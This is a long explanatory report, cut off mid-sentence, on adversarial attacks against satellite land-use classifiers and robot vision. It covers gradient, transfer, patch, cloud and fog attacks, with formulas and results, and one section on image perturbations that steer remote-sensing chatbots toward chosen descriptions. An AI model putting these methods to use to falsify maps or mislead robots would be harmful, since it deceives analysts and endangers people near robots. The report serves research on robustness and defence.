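# Adversarial attacks on remote sensing and robotic perception systems

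## What are adversarial attacks, and how do satellite and robot vision systems work?

An adversarial attack on a vision system is a deliberate change to an image, or to the scene in front of a camera, that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The change is called a perturbation, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. The best-known perturbations are so faint that a person cannot tell the two images apart even side by side, yet the model mislabels the altered one, often with high confidence, after labeling the original correctly. These attacks leave the model unchanged, unlike data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data.

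The satellite and robot vision models in this report are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Developers adjust a network's numerical settings, called weights, on labelled examples until its outputs match the labels. These networks sort satellite images into forest, farmland and housing, or identify the object in front of a robot and where to grip it. Other software then acts on the output, usually without a person checking each image, so a wrong label can distort a deforestation statistic or cause a robot arm to make the wrong movement.

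Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" after finding hardly visible perturbations that changed the network's label for every image they tried. Researchers had known of a similar weakness in simple spam filters since 2004. Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017), in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, showed that the vision system of a humanoid robot, the iCub, was also vulnerable. Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, showed the same for systems that classify satellite photographs. The robot and satellite teams each believed their study was the first of its kind.

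### From satellite sensor to land-use map

Sentinel-2, a European Space Agency (ESA) mission that photographs land in visible and infrared light, is a convenient example because its processing steps are public. The sensor measures how much sunlight the ground reflects in several wavelength bands. Ground software then projects the measurements onto a map using an elevation model and converts them into reflectance, the share of incoming sunlight that is reflected. The ground sample distance, which is the width of ground each pixel covers, is 10, 20 or 60 metres depending on the band, according to EODC, an Earth-observation data centre.

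A second stage removes the effect of the air. The software corrects for scattering by air molecules and aerosols and for absorption by gases such as ozone and water vapour, according to ESA's *Sentinel-2 MSI User Guide*. According to ESA's description of the algorithm, it also produces a rough map that marks each pixel as cloud, cloud shadow, vegetation, soil, water or snow, which lets users discard the cloudy parts. The finished product comes in square tiles 110 kilometres wide, with centres 100 kilometres apart so that neighbours overlap.

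A tile of that size has 11,000 pixels along each side at the finest resolution, far more than a typical classifier accepts, so software cuts it into small squares called chips. *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (Huang and Hu, 2026) describes EuroSAT, a widely used benchmark of 27,000 labelled Sentinel-2 chips in ten land-cover classes. Each chip is 64 pixels wide, or 640 metres on the ground at 10 metres per pixel. A classifier takes one chip and returns a score for every class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Labelling the nearly 30,000 chips in a tile and placing each label at its chip's location produces a coarse land-use map. Other systems use semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel, or object detection, which draws boxes around things such as vehicles.

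An attacker can interfere with this chain by changing either the ground or the image files. Changing the ground is a physical attack. It means adding paint, sheeting or some other material so that a sensor that is working correctly records a misleading image. Haze, the angle of view, the projection and the atmospheric correction all alter the pattern before it reaches the classifier. Czaja and colleagues add that the scene itself changes between satellite passes, as crops grow and snow falls. They also note that a single image from the IKONOS satellite can span 11.3 kilometres, which rules out subtly repainting the whole scene and limits the attacker to a few areas of modest size. How useful such an area is to the attacker depends on the image's resolution. A painted square 20 metres wide fills about four pixels at 10 metres per pixel, and 1,600 pixels at half a metre per pixel.

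In a digital attack, the attacker changes the image files. Someone with access to an archive, a download server or the classifier's storage can set each pixel to an exact value, regardless of weather or season. A perturbation added before atmospheric correction has to survive that correction, while one added to the finished image chips reaches the model unchanged.

### From a robot's cameras to a grasp

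A robot that picks up objects commonly carries a colour camera and a depth camera, which records the distance to the nearest surface at each pixel. Recognition starts from the colour image. On the iCub robot, software crops a region around the object, and a network already trained on everyday photographs turns the crop into 4,096 numbers called features. A small linear classifier for each known object then scores these features, and the robot chooses the object with the highest score. Keeping the classifiers separate lets the robot update them on the spot when a human teacher corrects its answer, without retraining the large network, which it lacks the computing power to do.

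After a robot identifies an object, such as a mug, it must decide where to hold it. Grasping software proposes many candidate grips, each with a position, an angle and an opening width for the fingers. In many systems, a second network uses the depth image around each candidate to estimate how likely that grip is to succeed. This estimate is called a grasp quality score. The software picks the highest-scoring grip, a motion planner computes joint movements that bring the gripper there without hitting anything, and the arm carries them out. Newer vision-language-action models combine these stages in one network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements.

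Attackers have different ways to mislead a robot's vision system than a satellite's. A sticker on the object or the table alters the colour image but hardly changes the depth image, since a flat print has almost no relief. To mislead a grasp score computed from depth, an attacker would more naturally change the object's shape. A digital attack goes through the link between the cameras and the robot's computer. The short distance between camera and object helps the attacker, because a pattern a few centimetres across can fill a large part of the image, but the camera may also move around the object and record the pattern from many angles.

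### The formal definition and the loss gradient

An image is, to a classifier, a list of numbers: one brightness value per pixel and colour, which we can scale to run from 0 to 1. Write x for this list, f for the classifier and y for the correct label. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, define an adversarial example as an altered input x′ that meets two conditions:

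‖x′ − x‖ is small, and f(x′) ≠ y.

The double bars stand for a measure of distance. The most common choice, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single value. Limiting it to a budget ε means that no brightness value changes by more than ε. Another choice, ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which permits a large change in a few places if the rest stays nearly the same. Both are rough proxies for whether a person would notice the changes.

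Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that produced a chosen wrong label. Many later attacks instead fix ε and search for the most damaging image within that limit. The search uses the loss, J(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the model's weights. The loss is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.1 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 90% and 4.6 when it gives it 1%.

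During training, developers compute how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjust the weights to reduce it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes how a small change in each pixel value would affect the loss. The result is the gradient ∇ₓJ, which has one entry for each pixel value in the image. The attacker can raise the loss by brightening values whose entries are positive and darkening those whose entries are negative. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, computes all the entries in one pass.

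Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, +1 or −1, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε. An ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately, so changing one value by less than ε doesn't allow a larger change to another. This makes the full ε move the best single step as long as the loss is roughly linear over such short distances.

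### How tiny changes add up

A linear model with two classes makes the arithmetic visible. Take a chip of 64 by 64 pixels with three colours, which gives 12,288 values, and a model that separates crop fields from housing. The model multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the products and a constant:

s = w·x + b

A positive score s means "crop field" and a negative one means "housing". The function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts the score into a probability of "crop field". Suppose every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and an unaltered picture of a field scores s = 2, which gives an 88% probability of "crop field".

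For this model, the loss gradient points in the opposite direction to the weights, so the fast gradient sign method darkens each value that has a positive weight and brightens each value that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.05·ε, so all 12,288 together lower it by 614.4·ε. The smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image file can record is 1/255. Setting ε to that value lowers the score by 2.41, provided no pixel is already fully black or white, which is enough to make the model classify the field as housing.

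| Change to each value | Score s | Probability of "crop field" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.00 | 88% |
| 1/255, direction chosen at random | about 2.00 | 88% |
| 1/255, direction from the gradient | −0.41 | 40% |
| 2/255, direction from the gradient | −2.82 | 6% |

Random noise of the same strength typically changes the score by only about 0.02, because its upward and downward effects largely cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule for the adversarial change in the score as ε·m·n, where ε is the change per pixel, m is the average size of a weight, and n is the number of input values. The change in the score therefore grows with n, even though the change per pixel stays the same. They tested a model of this type on handwritten 3s and 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. That is a large change per pixel, but people can still read the digits because the images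 are almost purely black and white.

It is less certain that the same mechanism explains the weakness of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it does, because designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. Measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) are evidence against this. If the argument held, an image and its adversarial version should lie within one region where the network behaves as a linear function. Instead, they lay in different regions, and the network was more non-linear along the attack direction than along a random one. Attackers can still use the gradient effectively either way, but the sum in the table is exact only for linear models.

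### Many small steps

A gradient describes the loss near the current image, and after a step of size ε it may point elsewhere. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each, clipping the image back into the permitted range whenever it strayed. If a pixel started at 100 on the 0–255 scale and ε is 8, it may lie anywhere from 92 to 108, and a step to 109 goes back to 108. The general form, projected gradient descent, is

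xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, replaces any image outside the budget with the nearest one inside it. On 50,000 photographs the one-step method already halved a standard classifier's accuracy at the smallest budget that Kurakin and colleagues tried, but raising ε mostly buried the picture in noise. The iterative versions confused the classifier more often and left the content recognisable.

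To test how close this procedure comes to finding the worst possible perturbation, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different perturbed images with nearly identical losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and the method has since become a standard benchmark. The evidence came from small pictures of digits and everyday objects, and the conjecture does not cover attackers who use other means.

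### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

The formulas so far describe an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label. A targeted attack aims for a specific wrong label. It replaces y in the loss with that label and subtracts the gradient step, so that the loss for the label falls. Someone hiding an illegal clearing needs the output "forest", while someone who only wants to spoil a map can use an untargeted attack. Success rates for the two goals are not comparable because, as Kurakin and colleagues noted, an untargeted attack can succeed just by making the model confuse one breed of sled dog with another. Tramèr and colleagues observe that papers proposing attacks tend to report targeted results and papers proposing defences tend to report untargeted ones, which is the harder test in each case.

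Computing a gradient requires the model's weights. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box when the attacker has little or no knowledge of it but may still be able to submit inputs and receive outputs. Cases in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights, are gray-box. White-box tests measure the worst case. An outsider attacking a government mapping service or a factory robot would usually start much closer to black-box conditions.

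In one black-box method, the attacker estimates the gradient by repeatedly changing the image slightly, submitting it, and recording how the scores change. According to NIST, recent versions typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The other method uses a surrogate, a model that the attacker owns. The attacker uses white-box methods to design an adversarial example against the surrogate, then submits it to the victim model. The attack has transferred if the victim model also misclassifies the example. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained surrogates on the outputs of two commercial classification services. With 800 queries to each service, they produced adversarial examples that Amazon's service misclassified 96% of the time and Google's 89% of the time.

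Those figures overstate how reliably the method works. In the same team's laboratory tests on handwritten digits, a neural network misclassified 38% of the examples designed against a neural network, but only about 1% to 12% of those designed against other types of model. An attack is more likely to transfer when the surrogate resembles the victim, but a black-box attacker cannot check whether it does. For overhead images, *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (Xu and Ghamisi, 2022) proposed attacking the early layers of the surrogate. Networks with different designs tend to compute similar features in those layers, such as fine spatial detail, so they may share weak points.

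### Patches and the physical world

An attacker who can edit the image file can change every pixel slightly, but one who can alter only the physical scene needs a pattern that covers a small area, though it can be conspicuous. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) produced such patterns in *Adversarial Patch*. They pasted a patch into many training photographs at random positions, sizes and rotations, and adjusted its pixels by gradient steps to raise the average log-probability of a target class. Because the patch is optimized over many backgrounds, it works in scenes the attacker has never photographed. In their demonstration, a classifier labelled a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence, and "toaster" with 99% confidence after they placed a printed sticker of the patch beside the banana.

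The result has limits that matter for both maps and robots. A patch had to be larger to fool an unfamiliar model, and it fooled a third-party phone app only when it took up a significant fraction of the image. Brown and colleagues also attributed the patch's power to the classification task, in which a model must give the whole image one label and so chooses the most striking item. They expected an object detector to report a toaster where the sticker lay, without changing its output for the rest of the scene. Hiding an object from a detector requires a different optimisation goal, such as lowering the objectness score, which is the detector's confidence that a region contains any object.

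The random placement of the patch is a case of expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed for a broader problem. Kurakin and colleagues had shown that many printed adversarial images still misled a classifier through a phone camera, but their camera pointed roughly straight at the page. Perturbations made for one exact image often fail when the angle or the light changes. Athalye and colleagues built those changes into the search. They chose a set T of transformations t, such as rotations, distances, lighting and camera noise, and looked for the x′ that maximises

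the average over t of: log P(target | t(x′)) − λ·d(t(x′), t(x))

The first term rewards the target label across all the simulated views. The second penalises visible difference, d, and λ sets the balance between the two. At every step the computer draws a fresh sample of transformations, averages their gradients and updates the pattern. For solid objects, t includes rendering a coloured surface in three dimensions. The team 3D-printed a turtle with such a surface and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. The classifier gave the target label, "rifle", in 82 photographs, another wrong label in 16 and the correct label in 2. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso received that label in only 59.

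Making a perturbation robust to a wider range of transformations generally requires making it more visible. Its robustness also depends on whether T resembles the conditions at the time of the attack. T has to cover the camera's distances and angles around a table for a robot, and pixel size, haze and the seasons for a satellite.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

Because a defence changes what an attacker must do, a fair test lets the attacker adapt to it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with knowledge of how the defence works.

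Suppose an operator adds a filter that cleans each image before classification, and the filter includes a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. Projected gradient descent then stalls, so the system appears safe. An adaptive attacker can get around this by running the image through the real filter but computing the gradient as if the filter had left the image unchanged. This approximation is often close enough to work because a good filter changes the image only slightly. If the defence instead changes images at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, which is another use of expectation over transformation.

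Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had already been tested against some attacks adapted to them. They circumvented all thirteen using only known techniques, cutting accuracy well below what the original papers had reported. No single attack worked on every defence, so they had to analyse how each one worked. Robust accuracy, which is a model's accuracy under a specified attack, is therefore an upper limit that a better-designed attack may lower.

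## How can altered pixels make a land-use classifier fail?

An attacker who can overwrite image files but does not know the classifier's weights must either design the attack on a surrogate model and transfer it, or query the classifier and use its outputs. Plain gradient attacks often transfer poorly because they exploit details of the surrogate that the target model does not share. Much of the research on digital attacks against overhead images has therefore looked for perturbations that cause errors in many networks.

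### Mixup-Attack, step by step

Mixup-Attack is the early-layer method that Xu and Ghamisi proposed in 2022. The attacker first picks ten land-use classes, takes one random training image from each, and averages the ten images pixel by pixel:

x̃ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀) / 10

The average is a blur that belongs to no class. The attacker then runs both the blur and the image under attack through the surrogate, but only as far as its first pooling layer, an early layer that condenses neighbouring values into one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference between the two sets of features. Reducing this difference moves the early features of a harbour image, for example, closer to those of the blur.

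This goal takes no account of the label, so the attacker adds the usual cross-entropy loss J with a small weight β and maximises the sum:

L = −KL(features of x, features of x̃) + β·J(θ, x, y)

For Mixup-Attack, β is 0.0005. The last ingredient is momentum, a running total of past gradients that keeps the search from changing direction at every step:

gₜ₊₁ = gₜ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α·gₜ₊₁ / ‖gₜ₊₁‖∞ )

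Dividing by ‖∇L‖₁, the sum of the absolute gradient entries, gives each step's gradient equal weight in the total. Dividing by the largest entry of g moves the most sensitive pixel value by the full step α and the rest by less. Clipping keeps pixel values within their valid range. The attack takes five such steps.

Xu and Ghamisi tested it on two sets of labelled images. UC Merced has 2,100 aerial images in 21 land-use classes, at 0.3 metres per pixel. AID has 10,000 Google Earth images in 30 classes, at roughly 0.5 to 8 metres per pixel. They used half of each set for training and half for testing. The table gives results on AID for perturbations designed on ResNet18, a small, widely used network. The attack columns show the share of all test images that the victim model misclassified.

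| Victim model | Error on unaltered images | Single-step attack | Iterative attack | Mixup-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 10% | 23% | 48% | 82% |
| VGG16 | 10% | 29% | 71% | 76% |
| Inception-v3 | 7% | 39% | 56% | 77% |
| ResNet101 | 7% | 29% | 69% | 92% |
| DenseNet201 | 4% | 24% | 72% | 82% |
| RegNetX-16GF | 4% | 23% | 60% | 87% |

Xu and Ghamisi call the figures in the last three columns success rates, but these include images that the victim model would have misclassified without the attack. ResNet101 misclassified only 7% of the unaltered images, so Mixup-Attack must have caused new errors on at least 85% of the test set.

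Mixup-Attack's gain over the ordinary iterative attack is 34 percentage points for AlexNet but only 4 for VGG16. With AlexNet as the surrogate and DenseNet121 as the victim, the iterative attack reached 46% and Mixup-Attack 47%. An attacker who picks an unsuitable surrogate may therefore gain almost nothing from the more elaborate method.

Xu and Ghamisi also measured how much each part of Mixup-Attack contributed when ResNet18 was the surrogate and Inception-v3 the victim. On UC Merced, cross-entropy alone had a 32% success rate, adding the feature term raised it to 65%, and adding momentum raised it to 71%. The feature term made less difference on AID, where the rates were 56%, 65% and 77%. It also weakens the attack on the surrogate itself, because it draws the search away from that model's own weak points. Against ResNet18 on UC Merced, the iterative attack succeeded every time and Mixup-Attack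 83% of the time.

The strength of these perturbations is unclear because Xu and Ghamisi set both ε and α to 1 without giving the pixel scale. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, an ε of 1 would let the attacker replace the whole picture, so the unit is probably one grey level out of 255 or one unit of a standardised scale. The published update rule also has no step that returns the image to within ε of the original. Taken literally, it lets a five-step attack move a pixel up to five times as far as the single-step attack does, which could explain part of the gap between those columns. Xu and Ghamisi describe the altered images as very similar to the originals, but their success rates can't be compared directly with those of later attacks without a known perturbation limit.

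They released a set of these images, called UAE-RS, so that researchers could test defences, such as purification with diffusion models, on the same examples. For the classification part, they used a variant called Mixcut-Attack, which stitches together strips from the ten images instead of averaging them. On the AID half of the set, the accuracy of 15 networks other than the surrogate fell from 88–96% to 6–23%. On the UC Merced half, it fell to 17–41%.

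### Maps that label every pixel

An attacker targeting a segmentation model has to make it mislabel thousands of pixels in one image. Xu and Ghamisi adapted Mixup-Attack to this task by summing the cross-entropy loss over all pixels. They tested it on aerial images of the German town of Vaihingen, at 9 centimetres per pixel, and on QuickBird satellite images of Zurich, at 62 centimetres per pixel.

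The success rates that Xu and Ghamisi report are the share of pixels the model labelled wrongly, including any it would have mislabelled without the attack. They do not give the error rate for unaltered images. On the Vaihingen dataset, single-step attacks against a network called SegNet had a success rate of 20%, whether they were designed on a network called FCN-8s or on any of three other surrogates. Because the rate hardly changed with the surrogate, it is probably close to SegNet's ordinary error rate, which would mean that the single-step attacks had almost no effect. Mixup-Attack reached 72%, of which perhaps 50 percentage points are due to the attack.

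The mean F1 score gives a firmer comparison because Xu and Ghamisi report it with and without the attack. It averages the F1 scores of all classes, each of which combines the share of the model's detections that are correct with the share of the class's true pixels that the model finds. The attack lowered SegNet's mean F1 score from 79 to 18 on Vaihingen, where the model labelled most altered pixels as low vegetation, and from 76 to 36 on Zurich.

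Xu and Ghamisi suggest that networks which use context from the whole image resist attacks better, citing ContextNet, which fell from 81 to 48 on Vaihingen. Their results for PSPNet, which also pools information across the whole image, make this doubtful. PSPNet dropped from 83 to 21 on Vaihingen but only from 78 to 65 on Zurich. The images seem to have mattered at least as much as the network.

### Transfer attacks since 2022

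All the classifiers in the Mixup-Attack tests were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. Among newer designs, vision transformers cut the image into patches and compare them with one another, while Mamba models scan the patches in sequence and keep a running summary. A perturbation designed on a convolutional network may not affect the features these newer models rely on.

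*Distillation-Based Cross-Model Transferable Adversarial Attack for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2025), by researchers at Fudan University, changes the surrogate, the model used to craft the attack, to help the altered images fool other models. The researchers used distillation to train a convolutional network, ResNet50, to match both a Mamba model's output probabilities and the correct labels. The attack then estimates which early features matter most to the surrogate's decision and disrupts them. It ran for 30 steps with a budget, or limit on pixel changes, of 16, evidently on the 0–255 scale.

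The team tested 14 victim models, including transformers, Mamba models and versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Average accuracy fell from 92% to 14% on AID, from 94% to 25% on UC Merced, and from 86% to 10% on NWPU-RESISC45, a set of 31,500 images in 45 classes. The article calls the lower figures success rates, but they make sense only as accuracies. The averages include an ordinary ResNet50, which has the same design as the surrogate. The attack's average success rate was higher than that of the best earlier attack by 3, 8 and 13 percentage points on the three sets, respectively. On AID and UC Merced, the distilled surrogate did better against transformers, CLIP and Mamba but poorly against convolutional networks. The researchers concede that people can sometimes see the perturbation.

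Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* that Mixup-Attack's blending of whole images can destroy the content that should guide the search. They instead blend only a random rectangle of the image with part of another image, and average the gradient over 25 rounds of blending at each step. They also replace cross-entropy with the model's raw score for the true class, because the gradient of cross-entropy can nearly vanish when a model is very sure of its answer. Finally, they penalise perturbations that do not vary smoothly from pixel to pixel, on the theory that fine-grained noise exploits quirks of the surrogate model.

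Perturbations designed on ResNet-34, using 30 steps and a budget of 16, succeeded against other models 90% of the time on average. Liu and colleagues attacked only images that every model had classified correctly, so ordinary errors do not inflate this figure. The images show single aircraft, however, and it is unknown whether the method works as well on farmland or housing. Success against Inception-ResNet-v2 rose from 47% without the smoothness term to 75% at its highest setting, but that setting weakened the attack against the other models.

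These experiments are black-box only in a limited sense, because the surrogate and the victim are normally trained on the same labelled images. *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) notes that attacks that build a substitute for the victim make a similar assumption, namely that the attacker can obtain some of the training or validation data and see the victim's predictions. Someone attacking a mapping agency may be able to do neither. Tests on public benchmarks therefore probably overstate how well a perturbation would transfer to a model trained on private data, though none of these studies measured by how much.

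### Perturbations disguised as cloud

A perturbation can be visible if an analyst would accept it as weather. In *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) overlaid images with artificial clouds made from Perlin noise, a texture that film and game studios use for smoke and cloud. The Perlin algorithm places a random arrow at every corner of a grid and blends smoothly between them. Adding up several grids, from coarse to fine, gives a cloud with both broad shapes and wispy edges.

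The five grids in this attack contain more than 11,000 numbers, too many to adjust one by one. Ma and colleagues trained a small network to generate all the arrows in the grids from 52 numbers, and added five numbers to weight the grids and one to set the cloud's thickness. An evolutionary search maintains a population of 100 clouds, combines them into new ones, and keeps a new cloud if it lowers the target classifier's confidence in the correct label without altering the image too much. The attacker needs the classifier's output probabilities, but not its gradients or a surrogate model.

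The clouds made eight convolutional networks misclassify 91% of the UC Merced images and 95% of the NWPU images that they had originally classified correctly. Successful attacks took an average of 207 queries on UC Merced and 149 on NWPU. The search tests 100 clouds per round, so it had often run for only one or two rounds. Trying a couple of hundred random clouds and keeping the most damaging one may work nearly as well, in which case the results would reflect the networks' general weakness on cloudy scenes as much as the quality of the search.

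Disguising the attack as cloud makes it somewhat less effective. Square Attack, an established query method that adds coloured blocks and stripes, succeeded at least 99% of the time on both UC Merced and NWPU with a budget of 0.05. It needed slightly more queries than the cloud attack on UC Merced and fewer on NWPU, but a person can easily spot the stripes. Clouds designed on one model also worked only moderately well on others, with average transfer rates of 34% to 48% on UC Merced and 43% to 70% on NWPU, depending on the surrogate model.

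Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, used the same kind of noise to make fog, but adjusted it with gradients. Their attack has no ε limit. Each final pixel is a blend of 60% fog and 40% original image, so a black pixel brightens by 31 to 153 grey levels out of 255. Most of this brightening comes from ordinary random fog. The gradient search makes 20 adjustments of 1/255 to the fog mask, which can shift the blended image by only about 10 grey levels, ignoring smoothing.

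That small adjustment seems to cause most of the errors. Most models kept over 90% of their normal accuracy under fog of the same density without the adjustment. When the attacker knew the model, the adjusted fog succeeded on 97% of UC Merced images and nearly all NWPU images. Zhuang and colleagues also designed fog using three networks together and tested it on five others, where it succeeded on average 52% of the time on UC Merced and 84% on NWPU. They attribute this transfer to the fog's broad, smooth structure, which fits what Liu and colleagues found when they penalised fine-grained noise.

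The wrong label depends partly on the scene. In the cloud attack, every attacked network labeled most baseball diamonds as golf courses, and in the fog attack, chaparral (dry scrubland) was mostly mislabeled as forest. An untargeted attack can therefore bias a land-cover statistic in a predictable direction.

Although both methods imitate weather, they are digital attacks, because nobody can shape real fog into a chosen pattern. The experiments also passed aerial photographs straight to a classifier. An operator who screens for cloud first, as the standard Sentinel-2 processing allows, might discard the altered chip. This would prevent the false label but lose the observation, which might be enough for someone trying to hide a fresh clearing until the next cloud-free satellite pass.

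### Comparing two dates

In semantic change detection, a model receives two images of the same place taken at different times. It predicts which pixels changed and their land cover before and after, such as forest to bare soil. An attacker might be able to alter only one of the images, for example the new one but not one that the operator archived years ago.

Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, tested each case. They attacked two convolutional, two transformer and two Mamba models on four datasets, ranging from city images at 0.1 metres per pixel to dryland images at 30 metres. The attacker knew the model and used ten steps of projected gradient descent with ε = 2/255, much smaller than the 16/255 in the recent transfer attacks. They measured success as the relative fall in an F-score that counts a changed pixel as correct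 only if the model detects the change and classifies the land cover correctly. The ranges below cover the six models' averages over the four datasets.

| Image altered | Fall in overall score | Fall for "before" labels | Fall for "after" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier only | 60–73% | 84–91% | 30–59% |
| Later only | 53–70% | 25–58% | 82–89% |
| Both | 85–90% | 86–91% | 84–90% |

The models combine information from both dates, so perturbing the new image also corrupts the labels for the old one. An untouched archive image is therefore only a partial safeguard. Changes that were not optimised did little harm. Weak random noise within the same limit lowered the score by less than 0.1%, and shifting the images by up to one pixel lowered it by 1% to 3%.

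When both images were altered, the models still found many of the changes. The score for detecting change, regardless of type, fell by only 23% to 32%. But on three of the four datasets, at least 95% of the real changes that the model still detected had the wrong before-and-after labels. An analyst checking such a map would see changes in believable places and might not notice that the labels are wrong.

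The attack was less reliable at hiding a change altogether. Across all models and datasets, it erased 2% to 44% of the changes that a model had detected in the unaltered images. It also produced false alarms, and in the worst case a model marked 67% of unchanged cropland pixels as changed. The attack was not designed to hide changes, and when Yu and colleagues aimed it at the change mask instead, the score for detecting change fell by 70% to 86%.

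These perturbations hardly transferred between models. When the attacker designed them on one model and used them against another, the score fell by an average of 4%. The largest fall, 27%, occurred between two models that share an image encoder, the part of the network that extracts features. Yu and colleagues used a plain gradient attack with a small budget and none of the techniques that Mixup-Attack and its successors use to improve transfer, so the result doesn't show that change detection is safer than scene classification. They also warn against treating it as evidence of black-box security.

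### Foundation models and chatbots

Almost all of this evidence concerns models trained for a single task. According to *REOBench* (2025), an earlier benchmark by Mei and colleagues covered scene classification and object detection. *REOBench* itself tests geospatial foundation models, which are large networks that developers train on broad collections of Earth images and then adapt to many tasks. It describes itself as the first study of how robust such models are, which is a wider question than how they respond to deliberate attack.

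Direct attacks on these models are still few, but the models' openness could help an attacker. When a developer adapts a public model, the attacker can download the same starting weights and use them as a surrogate. Yu and colleagues mention recent work that uses pretrained models this way to attack remote-sensing systems built on them. In Yu and colleagues' own tests, attacks transferred best between the two models that shared an encoder, which suggests why this might work.

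Remote-sensing chatbots, which answer written questions about an image, have received even less attention. *GeoThreat* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes targeted attacks on them as underexplored and proposes one. In these chatbots, an image encoder passes features to a language model. If an attacker can make the features of a residential area resemble those of an airport, the language model will tend to describe an airport.

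The attacker chooses a target image xₜ with the desired content and looks for a perturbation δ that solves

minimise the average over surrogates f of: D( f(x + δ), f(xₜ) ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where D measures the difference between two sets of features. The surrogates are public image encoders, such as those from CLIP. Earlier attacks mostly matched one summary of the whole image. Fu and colleagues argue that this is too coarse for overhead scenes, where the answer can depend on a small feature such as a runway as well as on its surroundings. GeoThreat therefore also matches individual patches, and concentrates on those that influence the encoder most and respond most strongly to the target.

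Fu and colleagues report that they had no access to the chatbots' weights, yet the altered images steered both general-purpose chatbots and GeoChat, a chatbot built for overhead images, towards the content of the target image. Many chatbots use CLIP or a similar encoder, so the surrogate may closely resemble part of the attacked chatbot even when the rest is secret.

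## Can a pattern on the ground fool a satellite classifier?

A pattern on the ground can fool a satellite classifier in simulation, at least when the images are sharp. No one appears to have published a test in which a satellite photographed such a pattern from orbit.

### What orbit adds to the attacker's problem

Pixel width is a bigger obstacle for an attacker than the satellite's height. A satellite looking almost straight down is nearly the same distance from everything in the scene, as Czaja and colleagues point out, so the attacker can predict fairly well how large a pattern will appear in the image. But each pixel records roughly the average light from the ground it covers, so detail finer than a pixel is lost. The attacker therefore has to build a physically large pattern suited to a particular satellite's ground sample distance.

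Satellites also tilt to photograph places beside their track. This tilt away from straight down, called the off-nadir angle, makes each pixel cover more ground and shifts the tops of tall objects in the image. At 30 degrees, a pattern on a roof 10 metres high appears about 6 metres from its true position if the elevation model leaves out buildings, or 12 pixels in an image with half-metre pixels. Patterns on flat ground can shift too, because registration, the step in which software aligns images from different dates, is imperfect.

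Haze lowers the pattern's contrast, and the height of the sun changes the pattern's brightness and the shadows across it. Repainting a large area whenever the crops or snow cover changed would be costly, so Czaja and colleagues assumed that one fixed pattern has to work on all dates.

When an attacker chooses a material, that choice sets the pattern's reflectance in every band. Green paint that matches leaves to the eye may reflect much less near-infrared light than leaves do, so a classifier that uses that band could tell them apart. Sentinel-2 records 13 bands, from visible light to shortwave infrared, according to the US Geological Survey, so an attacker who picks a paint for its effect in one band must also accept its effect in the other twelve.

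### The first experiment

Czaja and colleagues simulated a ground pattern on images from Functional Map of the World, a collection of more than a million satellite images from 200 countries. Each image shows a place labelled with one of 63 uses, such as "stadium" or "crop field". Many places appear on several dates, so the team could test one pattern against real changes in season and viewing conditions.

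The test used only the 66 sequences with at least eight usable views. A usable view had an off-nadir angle below 30 degrees, cloud over no more than 20% of the image, and the sun at least 60 degrees above the horizon. The classifier, a network called CNN-I, also had to label the view correctly before the attack. These mild conditions excluded most winter scenes, because the sun never reaches 60 degrees beyond about 53 degrees of latitude, and at middle latitudes it does so only in the warmer months.

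The pattern was an opaque, flat square made of elements half a metre wide, each with a single colour. The team placed it at the centre of every view and used the ground sample distance recorded with each image to give it the right size in pixels. The attacker knew the classifier's weights and looked for the pattern r that would

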